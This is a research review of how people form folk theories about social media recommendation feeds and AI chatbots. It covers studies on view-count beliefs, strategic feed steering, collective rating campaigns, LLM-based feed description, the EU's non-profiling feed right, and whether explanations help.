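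Vera and Ghosh call this "algorithmic persistence" and present it as an idea to investigate, not an established effect. They recruited participants by asking what content people consistently tried to avoid, so anyone who had easily removed a subject was less likely to take part. The most common tactic, which nine of the 14 participants used, was to scroll away quickly. Only two had used TikTok's "Not interested" button, so the interviews don't contradict Liu and colleagues' finding about YouTube's equivalent.

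Some participants thought they were shown unwanted videos because the videos were popular. One kept getting clips from television shows even though she scrolled past them, and concluded that they must be "super viral right now". This is close to the view-count theory, which can appeal to people who have tried and failed to change their feeds. If their own behaviour doesn't seem to affect the feed, other people's behaviour seems the obvious explanation. But she might also have paused on the clips for longer than she realised, or TikTok might have been testing whether her tastes had changed.

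### How people act on their theories

The 34 interviewees in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, mostly users of RedNote and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), described three kinds of feedback. Explicit feedback is a direct statement of preference, such as "Not interested", which 21 had used. Unintentional implicit feedback comes from ordinary use, such as watching a video because it is interesting. The paper adds a third kind to these usual two, intentional implicit feedback, which covers ordinary actions that people take because they expect the service to treat them as a signal. Twenty people skipped posts for this reason and 14 clicked on them, though the service records the same action whether or not the user meant it as a signal.

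Some interviewees stopped using the feed for a while. One did so after watching a couple of videos about OpenAI and then getting a flood of videos about AI, and he saw fewer of them when he came back. Another interviewee noticed that she had to press "Not interested" several times before similar posts became much rarer. She guessed that the platform was reducing them gradually to see whether she noticed. She may be wrong about the motive, but pressing repeatedly is what worked for Liu and colleagues' accounts.

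Steering a feed can also mean giving up something enjoyable. One of Mozilla's survey respondents avoided "guilty pleasure" videos to keep similar ones out of the recommendations. Another used to log out of YouTube to watch Super Bowl commercials, then log back in.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe such behaviour with a simple model. Let z be a recommended item, b what the user does with it, and U(z, b) how much the user gets out of it. A naive user looks only at the present item:

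choose b to maximise U(z, b)

A strategic user thinks about the next T items, which depend on what she does now:

choose a way of behaving to maximise the expected value of U(z₁, b₁) + U(z₂, b₂) + … + U(z_T, b_T)

Suppose a video of a tree-felling accident is worth three points to the gardener today. She believes that if she watches it, each of her next five visits will show another accident video, worth one point, in place of a pruning video, worth two. She would gain three points now and lose five later, so she skips it. If she thought that watching it wouldn't affect her feed, she would watch it. Her tastes are the same in both cases, but the service would treat the skip as a sign of dislike. If her belief is wrong, she gives up three points today and gets no benefit later.

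Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 participants to test whether people behave this way. After a warm-up session, they told one group that the system would rely more on likes and dislikes, and another that it would rely more on listening time. A third group got no explanation. All the songs came at random from the same pool, so only the instructions differed. People in the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the group told about listening time.

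People told about listening time gave about three fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention likes. This suggests they weren't just doing what the researchers seemed to want. They seem to have started with the belief that likes matter and dropped it when they were told about listening time. The evidence that people changed how long they listened was weaker, and not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

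The researchers also told a random half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average and skipped more songs in the first five seconds, as if trying to teach the system quickly. However, the explanation of how the system worked had about the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations. If people followed the explanation only to get better songs, it should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. Habit or a wish to be helpful may therefore account for part of the result.

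Nearly half of the participants also said they did such things on real services, though the question gave examples, such as liking a song just to get similar ones, which may have prompted some to agree. Even so, Cen and colleagues have the best evidence that users' theories change what they do, because they recorded behaviour and controlled what participants believed.

### Changing what other people see

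Some users try to change what feeds recommend to other people. For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 American users of social media, streaming and music services in May 2025. Thirty-two had interacted with content, or avoided interacting with it, to affect other people's recommendations. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 42%. Most of those who had interacted for this reason wanted to promote creators they liked or supported. Of the 20 who had avoided interacting, eight wanted to limit content they considered harmful.

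The same motive can make people less willing to use the controls. One interviewee in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* swiped past posts instead of marking them "Not interested" because she thought many such marks might stop a post from reaching people who needed it. A TikTok user in Vera and Ghosh's study didn't block certain creators because his wife, a creator herself, said it wasn't their fault.

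One person's likes rarely make much difference to anyone else, but an organised group's might. Fedorova and colleagues analyse this with a mathematical model in which a service learns tastes from a table of users and items, but keeps only the strongest patterns because it can't learn everything. A minority with unusual tastes may then get the same recommendations as everyone else.

An example with invented numbers shows how a group could help. Suppose 100 readers each give a popular book a rating of 1, and nine others each give a little-known book a rating of 1. Each group's ratings form a pattern whose strength, called its singular value, is the square root of the number of readers in the group, so the two strengths are 10 and 3. If the service keeps only patterns stronger than 4, it discards the nine readers' pattern and recommends the popular book to them too.

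Now suppose 20 of the 100 readers also give the little-known book a rating of 0.8. The weaker pattern's strength rises to about 4.3, so the service keeps it and recommends the right book to the nine. The 20 helpers still get the popular book because they rate it higher. If they had given the little-known book 1.2, the service would have treated them as fans of it and recommended it to them as well. Helpers therefore need to rate the item high enough for the service to keep the pattern, but not so high that they spoil their own recommendations.

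Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and review books. When the simulated helpers added little-known books to their records, recommendations improved for the readers who wanted those books, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books acted as helpers, far more than a real campaign could expect to recruit. In the model, such a campaign can also benefit the service it is protesting against, because the helpers interact more.

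### Describing a feed in words

Large language models let people say what they want instead of hinting at it. A user could ask for "practical gardening, no accidents", and a model could check each post against that description. Milton and colleagues' workshop participants said they had no way to explain why they had watched something, and this would help with that problem.

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed and share it. Users can choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers argue that custom feeds aren't more common because people find it hard to describe what they want. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not think about how much sarcasm is too much until the wrong posts appear.

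To help, the researchers built an interviewer based on a language model. It asks what the feed is for, then which subjects it should cover, then what would make a post welcome or unwelcome. In an online study, 400 people first wrote their own description of a feed. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an interview or a second attempt at writing, with similar guidance but no interviewer. Their system used each description to select and rank real Bluesky posts.

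Among people who were interviewed, 48% preferred the feed the interview produced, 29% preferred the feed from their original description, and 23% had no preference. People who rewrote their descriptions on their own were split almost evenly between the old feed and the new one. The interview questions therefore seem to have helped beyond just making people think for longer. The interview helped most when the first description had left out a person's more unusual preferences.

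The study only compared feeds that people had described in words. It didn't include a feed ranked by engagement, so it can't show that describing a feed is better than letting a service learn from clicks. People also judged the feeds during the study, not after weeks of use. A description can go out of date, for example if the gardener asks for pruning videos in winter and forgets to change it in spring. A large share of people, 29%, preferred the version they wrote without help.

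Popowski and colleagues' method still takes more effort from users than clicking "Not interested", but it lets them say what they want in advance, whereas YouTube's buttons only let them correct a recommendation after it has appeared.

### The right to a feed without profiling

In the European Union, users of the largest services have a legal right to turn personalisation off. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation feed that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to assess things such as a person's interests or behaviour. Where a service offers several versions of a feed, Article 27 requires it to let users switch between them at any time, through a control that is easy to reach from the feed.

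A feed without profiling can still show videos from accounts the user doesn't follow. When TikTok introduced this option in 2023, it said that users who turned personalisation off would see popular videos from their own area and around the world. Someone who believes the view-count theory might choose this option to avoid popular videos, but would get a feed much closer to the one the theory describes.

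Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made the feed without profiling hard to find and switched people back to the profiled one. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and simple way to choose the feed without profiling, and to keep that choice when they closed and reopened the app. The ruling came in interim proceedings, and Meta said it would appeal.

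Even a lasting choice won't suit everyone. Three interviewees in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* had turned personalisation off on RedNote, either for privacy or because they feared becoming addicted. All three turned it back on because they found the posts much less relevant and engaging without it. One had used the app far less while it was off, which could count as a success for someone worried about addiction.

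## How accurate people's models of feeds are, and what makes them accurate

A user's theory of a feed can be accurate because it describes the mechanism correctly, predicts what the feed will show, or leads the user to actions that serve their aims. A theory can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another, so people can steer a feed even if they misunderstand how its software works.

### True theories that mislead and false ones that help

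A user's belief about a feed can be true but too incomplete to predict what the feed will show. Suppose Ruth wants to learn to prune apple trees and is tired of YouTube showing her videos of tree-felling accidents. She correctly believes that YouTube takes likes into account, so she expects the accident videos to disappear if she never likes them, even though she watches them to the end. Tests by Habib and colleagues suggest that they won't, because opening videos on a subject changed YouTube's homepage much more than liking them did.

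Tom believes YouTube sorts videos by view count, but the company's descriptions of its ranking contradict this. Because of his belief, he searches for pruning lessons and subscribes to two growers whose advice has worked in his garden. This works because it depends on the quality of the search results and the two channels, not on how the homepage ranks videos.

A false belief does harm only if it changes what someone does. Suppose Tom is better off searching than scrolling whenever more than 20% of the videos on his homepage are sensational. He thinks the share is 60%, but it is 25%. He would search even if he knew the true share, so his mistake does no harm. If the true share were 10%, the same belief would lead him to search when he would be better off scrolling.

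Other false theories waste people's effort. In *Users' Activity Logs*, Alashwali (2026) reanalysed 2021 interviews with 30 Google account holders in Saudi Arabia. Some confused the browsing history on their device with the activity records Google keeps on its servers. Someone making this mistake might clear their browser history to stop YouTube recommending accident videos. But that leaves the YouTube history in their Google account, which at the time kept watched videos and searches for 36 months by default.

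*Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) cites earlier research in which accurate mental models of a system generally led to more successful interactions. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a research review, a good mental model also helps a user understand the system's limits. Tom's theory doesn't help him understand those limits, so he can't tell when to stop relying on the theory.

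### Predicting 25 rankings

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested how well people can predict a feed without being told how it works. They recruited 1,250 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 25 ranking algorithms. The algorithms ranked political posts from many people's X feeds. Each post showed its text, date and numbers of likes, replies, reposts and views.

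Participants first studied a feed for at least a minute. It contained six posts that their algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low, and they could add more. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. They answered ten practice questions with feedback, followed by 30 test questions without it. Each correct answer beyond 15, the score expected from guessing, earned them ten cents.

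The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm well only if the idea behind it met three conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | A ranking that meets it | A ranking that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea comes to mind easily in that setting | Most likes | Most first-person pronouns |
| Compact | The user can think of it as a single idea | Best writing | Likes minus 20 times reposts, divided by views |
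| Aligned | The user and the system apply the idea in the same way | Newest first | Most likes, but with some posts randomly swapped |

All three conditions depend on the user as well as the algorithm. Sorting photographs into crows and ravens is an available idea for a birdwatcher but not for most other people. A doctor may see one disease where a patient sees a list of symptoms. A ranking by humour would not be "aligned" for anyone who didn't share the system's sense of humour. The term doesn't refer here to whether an AI system shares human values.

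Five of the 25 algorithms met all three conditions. They ranked posts by likes, recency, severe toxicity, writing quality or how factual the post sounded. Participants predicted these correctly on an average of 85% of the 30 test questions, compared with 54% for the other 20 algorithms. They were right 79.6% of the time on the hardest of the five to predict and 61.6% of the time on the easiest of the other 20.

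How much computation an algorithm needed made little difference to how well people predicted its choices. People predicted well when a large language model judged writing quality, even though nobody could follow its calculations by hand. They did little better than guessing when the algorithm ranked posts by the share of their punctuation marks that were commas.

Participants found it harder to work out how the algorithm worked than to apply that understanding. After the test, they described how they thought it worked. Those whose description matched the algorithm completely had predicted 97.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong. But only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a complete or close match, and 125 of those 133 had one of the five algorithms that met all the conditions.

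### Why people credit the counts

Among participants whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% believed it used likes, views or similar counts. By comparison, 19% wrongly thought posting time mattered, and 17% thought political leaning did.

Counts are an obvious thing to blame because anyone can see at a glance that one post has 40,000 views and another has 900, while judging which is better written means reading both. Many people have also heard that social media rewards engagement, so they may look at the counts first.

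A wrong theory about counts can also seem to work. When the algorithm put the newest posts first, ranking by views would have given the same answer for 71% of the pairs. Someone who believed the algorithm ranked by views could therefore expect to get about seven of the ten practice questions right, and might take that as good evidence for the theory.

However, the experiment may have encouraged the mistake. Its instructions mentioned engagement and posting time as possible factors, and participants had learned from a preliminary question that a feed can use them. Without this prompting, fewer than 44% might have thought of engagement.

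More than 50 participants said that when practice questions contradicted their theory, they added to it instead of dropping it. One started with posting time, then added replies, reposts and likes after getting some answers wrong. People whose theories had several factors rarely said how the factors combined. Someone who thinks a feed uses some unknown mixture of views, dates and politics can explain almost any order after seeing it, but can't predict it. The view-count theory makes a definite prediction that can be tested.

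### A false theory with a perfect score

Some participants had a feed that ranked posts by likes. In the pairs that the researchers used for this ranking, the post with more likes always had more views too. Someone who wrongly believed the feed ranked posts by views would therefore have got all 30 test questions right, and would never have discovered the mistake from the practice questions. Many participants did mention views, replies or reposts, and still predicted well.

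The agreement was perfect because each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. The result doesn't cover pairs of posts ranked closer together.

| Post | Likes | Views |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 600,000 |
| B | 2,000 | 250,000 |
| C | 1,800 | 400,000 |
| D | 10 | 900 |

Ranking by likes gives the order A, B, C, D, and ranking by views gives A, C, B, D. The experiment's questions covered only pairs like A and D, for which both theories give the same order. The theories differ only on the order of B and C, so the theory based on views is right for five of the six possible pairs.

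The theory based on views therefore fails for posts with similar numbers of likes, and for posts that many people see but few like, such as an insult that spreads because it angers people. It can also fail if the definition of a view changes, as it did for YouTube Shorts in 2025.

The belief that a feed ranks posts by views fails when someone uses it to promote a post on a feed that ranks by likes. If post D's author reloads the page 500,000 times and each reload counts as a view, D will have more views than posts B and C but still only ten likes, so the feed will leave it at the bottom. Users can rely on the correlation between likes and views to predict the order of posts they leave alone, but to change that order they need to know what the feed ranks by.

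In an earlier experiment by Popowski and colleagues, some participants predicted a ranking well for the wrong reasons. When the researchers chose new sets of posts without the correlations that had helped them, accuracy fell. In the main study, one woman scored 87% by always putting the shorter post first, although her algorithm used likes, reposts and views. Her method would probably have failed on other posts.

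The view-count theory can succeed on a real feed in the same way. It will seem right to someone with mostly popular tastes, because the videos that suit them also tend to have many views. It will work badly for a gardener whose homepage is full of pruning videos that few other people watch.

### From the experiment to real feeds

The experiment was simpler than real feeds. It used only political posts, which probably made differences in tone easier to notice than they would be among recipes, jokes and family news. None of the rankings were personalised, and each stayed the same throughout a session of about 20 minutes. People usually form their theories about real feeds over weeks or months, which gives them more time to learn, but the service may change its ranking during that time, so what they learn can go out of date.

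The results are also stronger evidence that meeting the three conditions makes a ranking predictable than that a ranking must meet all three to be predictable. The researchers themselves judged which conditions each algorithm met. In the earlier version of the study, people predicted a ranking by likes divided by views better than chance, although the researchers had classified it as not compact. The researchers found that other theories could explain this result, and they left the ranking out of the final study partly because an algorithm with two features was hard to classify.

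Popowski and colleagues expect most real feeds to be hard to predict because they aren't compact. "Engagement" comes to mind easily, but it covers many signals, and users don't know how much each one counts. But personalised feeds might be easier to predict, since "it picks what I like" is a simple idea that is often right. The researchers didn't test that idea.

They suggest that services could explain more precisely how much each signal counts, although this would also help people game the ranking. Even precise figures can mislead people, as when many readers misunderstood the weights that X published.

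### Whether explanations help

In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied a system simple enough to explain almost completely. Their "E-meter" estimated how positive or negative a text was from its individual words. Its estimates were wrong by about 16 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. One version showed only a dial with the overall rating, and the other also coloured each word to show how the system had judged it.

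In the main experiment, 41 people used one version or the other while writing about an emotional experience. Afterwards they rated how positive their writing was, how positive the meter had judged it to be, and how accurate they thought the meter was. The researchers used the gap between the first two ratings to measure how far the meter had departed from the writer's expectations. Their statistical model gives these estimates of perceived accuracy, where a higher number means the writer thought the meter was more accurate:

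| Gap between the writer's rating and the meter's | Dial only | Dial and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The coloured words reassured people who disagreed with the meter, because they could see it was responding to what they wrote. Without the colours, one person thought it was only measuring typing speed. But the colours made the meter seem less accurate to people who agreed with its overall rating, because they could see its mistakes, such as treating "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled".

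The estimates are rough because there were only 41 participants. They also measure people's confidence in the meter rather than their understanding of it. People who lost confidence after seeing how it handled "not thrilled" had correctly learned that it ignores context. Similarly, a good explanation of a feed might make a contented user trust it less.

People can also feel better about a system without understanding or controlling it. Springer and Whittaker cite research in which users were more satisfied with a news feed when they had controls that secretly did nothing.

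In a second paper, *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), Springer and Whittaker had 100 people try both versions of the meter. The participants expected the version with coloured words to work better but changed their minds after using it, perhaps because the colours distracted them. Springer and Whittaker suggest giving people a simple explanation first and more detail later, but a simple explanation can hide the system's errors.

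More recent research on social media has found similar preferences. Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) wanted explanations most when a recommendation was unfamiliar or didn't match their expectations, and they wanted them to be short and non-technical. In an experiment with 120 people, researchers compared explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. People who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations more favourably, and this knowledge made more difference to the ratings than the platform or style of explanation. Explanations may therefore be least useful to people who know little about algorithms, who need them most, although the ratings don't measure how much anyone learned.

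The explanations a platform gives can also be wrong. TikTok gives users up to eight kinds of reasons for a recommendation, such as that they liked similar videos or that the video is popular in their country. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) examined these reasons and, according to *WhichTok?* (2026), argued that they often had nothing to do with what the user had done. A user who keeps seeing "popular in your country" has reason to believe something like the view-count theory, whether or not popularity is why the video appeared.

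Even a correct explanation may not change how people behave. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that a post's position in a feed affects how much people engage with it, without their noticing the effect. The researchers recommend explaining ranking more clearly, but leave future studies to test whether this would reduce the effect.

Designers can also change the system to fit what people already believe. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* describes a dialogue system that adapted to users' mental models. People rated it as more usable than versions that didn't adapt, and more of their conversations with it succeeded. A feed could similarly rank posts by a rule that users can easily predict, though users might not like the posts it chose.

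### What people stop seeing when they leave

Someone who avoids the feed because of the view-count theory also stops seeing the evidence that could correct it, so they can go on believing the theory for years.

Suppose that 30% of visits to a feed are disappointing. A thousand people each visit five times, and leave for good if at least three of those visits disappoint them. About 163 people will leave through bad luck alone, after finding 64% of their visits disappointing on average. Another 168 or so will have no disappointing visits and will at first think far too highly of the feed. They can correct their opinion on later visits because they keep using the feed, but the people who left have no later visits to correct theirs.

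A person's theory of a feed can also become false after they stop using the feed. Someone who gave up on YouTube's homepage in 2008 because it ranked videos by popularity was right at the time, but YouTube has since changed its ranking repeatedly. In DeVito's account, people start to revise their theories when they notice that something is different, which is hard for someone who no longer looks at the feed. Research can go out of date too. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* tried to reproduce earlier audits of the service and found that results from a single audit often hold only for a short time.

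People who stop using feeds still hear about them from friends and the news. But this evidence is selective, because a journalist is more likely to write about a feed that recommended something terrible than about one that recommended a good pruning lesson.

A former user could check their estimate by returning to the feed and counting how many of the first 20 recommended videos are sensational. If the true share is 30%, the count will usually be around six, while someone who expects 64% would predict about 13. The test is easy, but it may misrepresent the feed because the recommendations will depend on an old viewing history.

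Correcting the theory isn't always worth the trouble. If Tom already gets all the pruning lessons he needs from search and his two growers, an accurate view of the homepage would make little difference to him. It would matter more if he wanted to discover new subjects.

### Theories of AI chatbots

People form folk theories of AI chatbots much as they do about feeds. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, found in focus groups that people drew their theories from their own use of chatbots, from what they thought terms such as "machine learning" meant, and from comparisons with familiar objects. These theories influenced how people used chatbots.

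People often describe chatbots as people because their most noticeable feature is that they write like people. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees in the United States and India had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information, so they used words such as "thinking". For *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, Di Lodovico (2025) interviewed 20 people about Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. They attributed mental states to it too, so human-like conversation can't be the only cause.

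These theories affect how people react when something goes wrong. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research in which people with a computing background, or a lot of experience with chatbots, treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the chatbot had acted of its own accord, and some became afraid of AI in general. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), some participants thought a flattering answer was the chatbot's attempt to persuade them. How people interpreted such answers affected whether they blamed the chatbot, its designers or themselves.

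A simple theory can also make people too trusting. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people went through most of the steps of booking a hotel with two chatbots, then drew where their data went. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used Expedia's. People drew simpler and more consistent diagrams for ChatGPT, and trusted that arrangement more. The researchers consider this important because people generally trust a company's own services more than those of outside companies. The ChatGPT booking involved at least two companies, so a simple picture of it could easily leave out a company that receives the data.

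Many theories about chatbots start from something true, as the view-count theory does. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives the example of people who think that a chatbot remembers everything they tell it, or nothing. The language model doesn't change during a conversation. It can use any text in its current input, which has a limited length, and the product around it may save information elsewhere. Someone who wants to remove a personal detail therefore needs to know where the product has stored it. Deleting one conversation may not be enough, just as clearing a browser's history doesn't clear the history saved in a Google account.

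Beliefs about chatbots can also go out of date. Someone who gave up on a chatbot because it knew nothing about recent events may not realise that many chatbots can now search the web. Lin found a similar assumption in the publishing policies of SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which as of April 2026 warned that some models have incomplete knowledge because their training data ends at a certain date. This is true of a model on its own, but not necessarily of a product that looks up current sources.

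As with feeds, people may be too impressed when a chatbot appears to get something right. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) analysed posts by people who had asked chatbots to tell their fortunes. The most common emotional reaction, in 34% of posts, was surprise that a prediction had matched reality. Many users took such coincidences as proof that the fortune-telling worked, for example when a job offer followed a prediction of better luck at work. People whose predictions failed may have been less likely to post.

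Chatbot users can test a theory more easily than feed users can. A gardener who wonders whether mentioning her climate improves the advice can ask the same question with and without it, in separate conversations. She would need to repeat this several times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. She can't do the same with a feed, because she doesn't control which videos the feed chooses from, and each thing she watches may change what comes next.

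However, predicting what a chatbot will do is less useful if the user needs a true answer. The gardener may correctly predict that it will give her a confident paragraph about when to prune, but she won't know whether the month is right until she checks it against a good source.

Knowing that a system is capable isn't enough to use it well either. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors using conventional resources, a difference that could easily have been chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors using conventional resources. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a summary combining the two assessments. Doctors who worked this way were 82–85% accurate, versus 75% for those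 using conventional resources.
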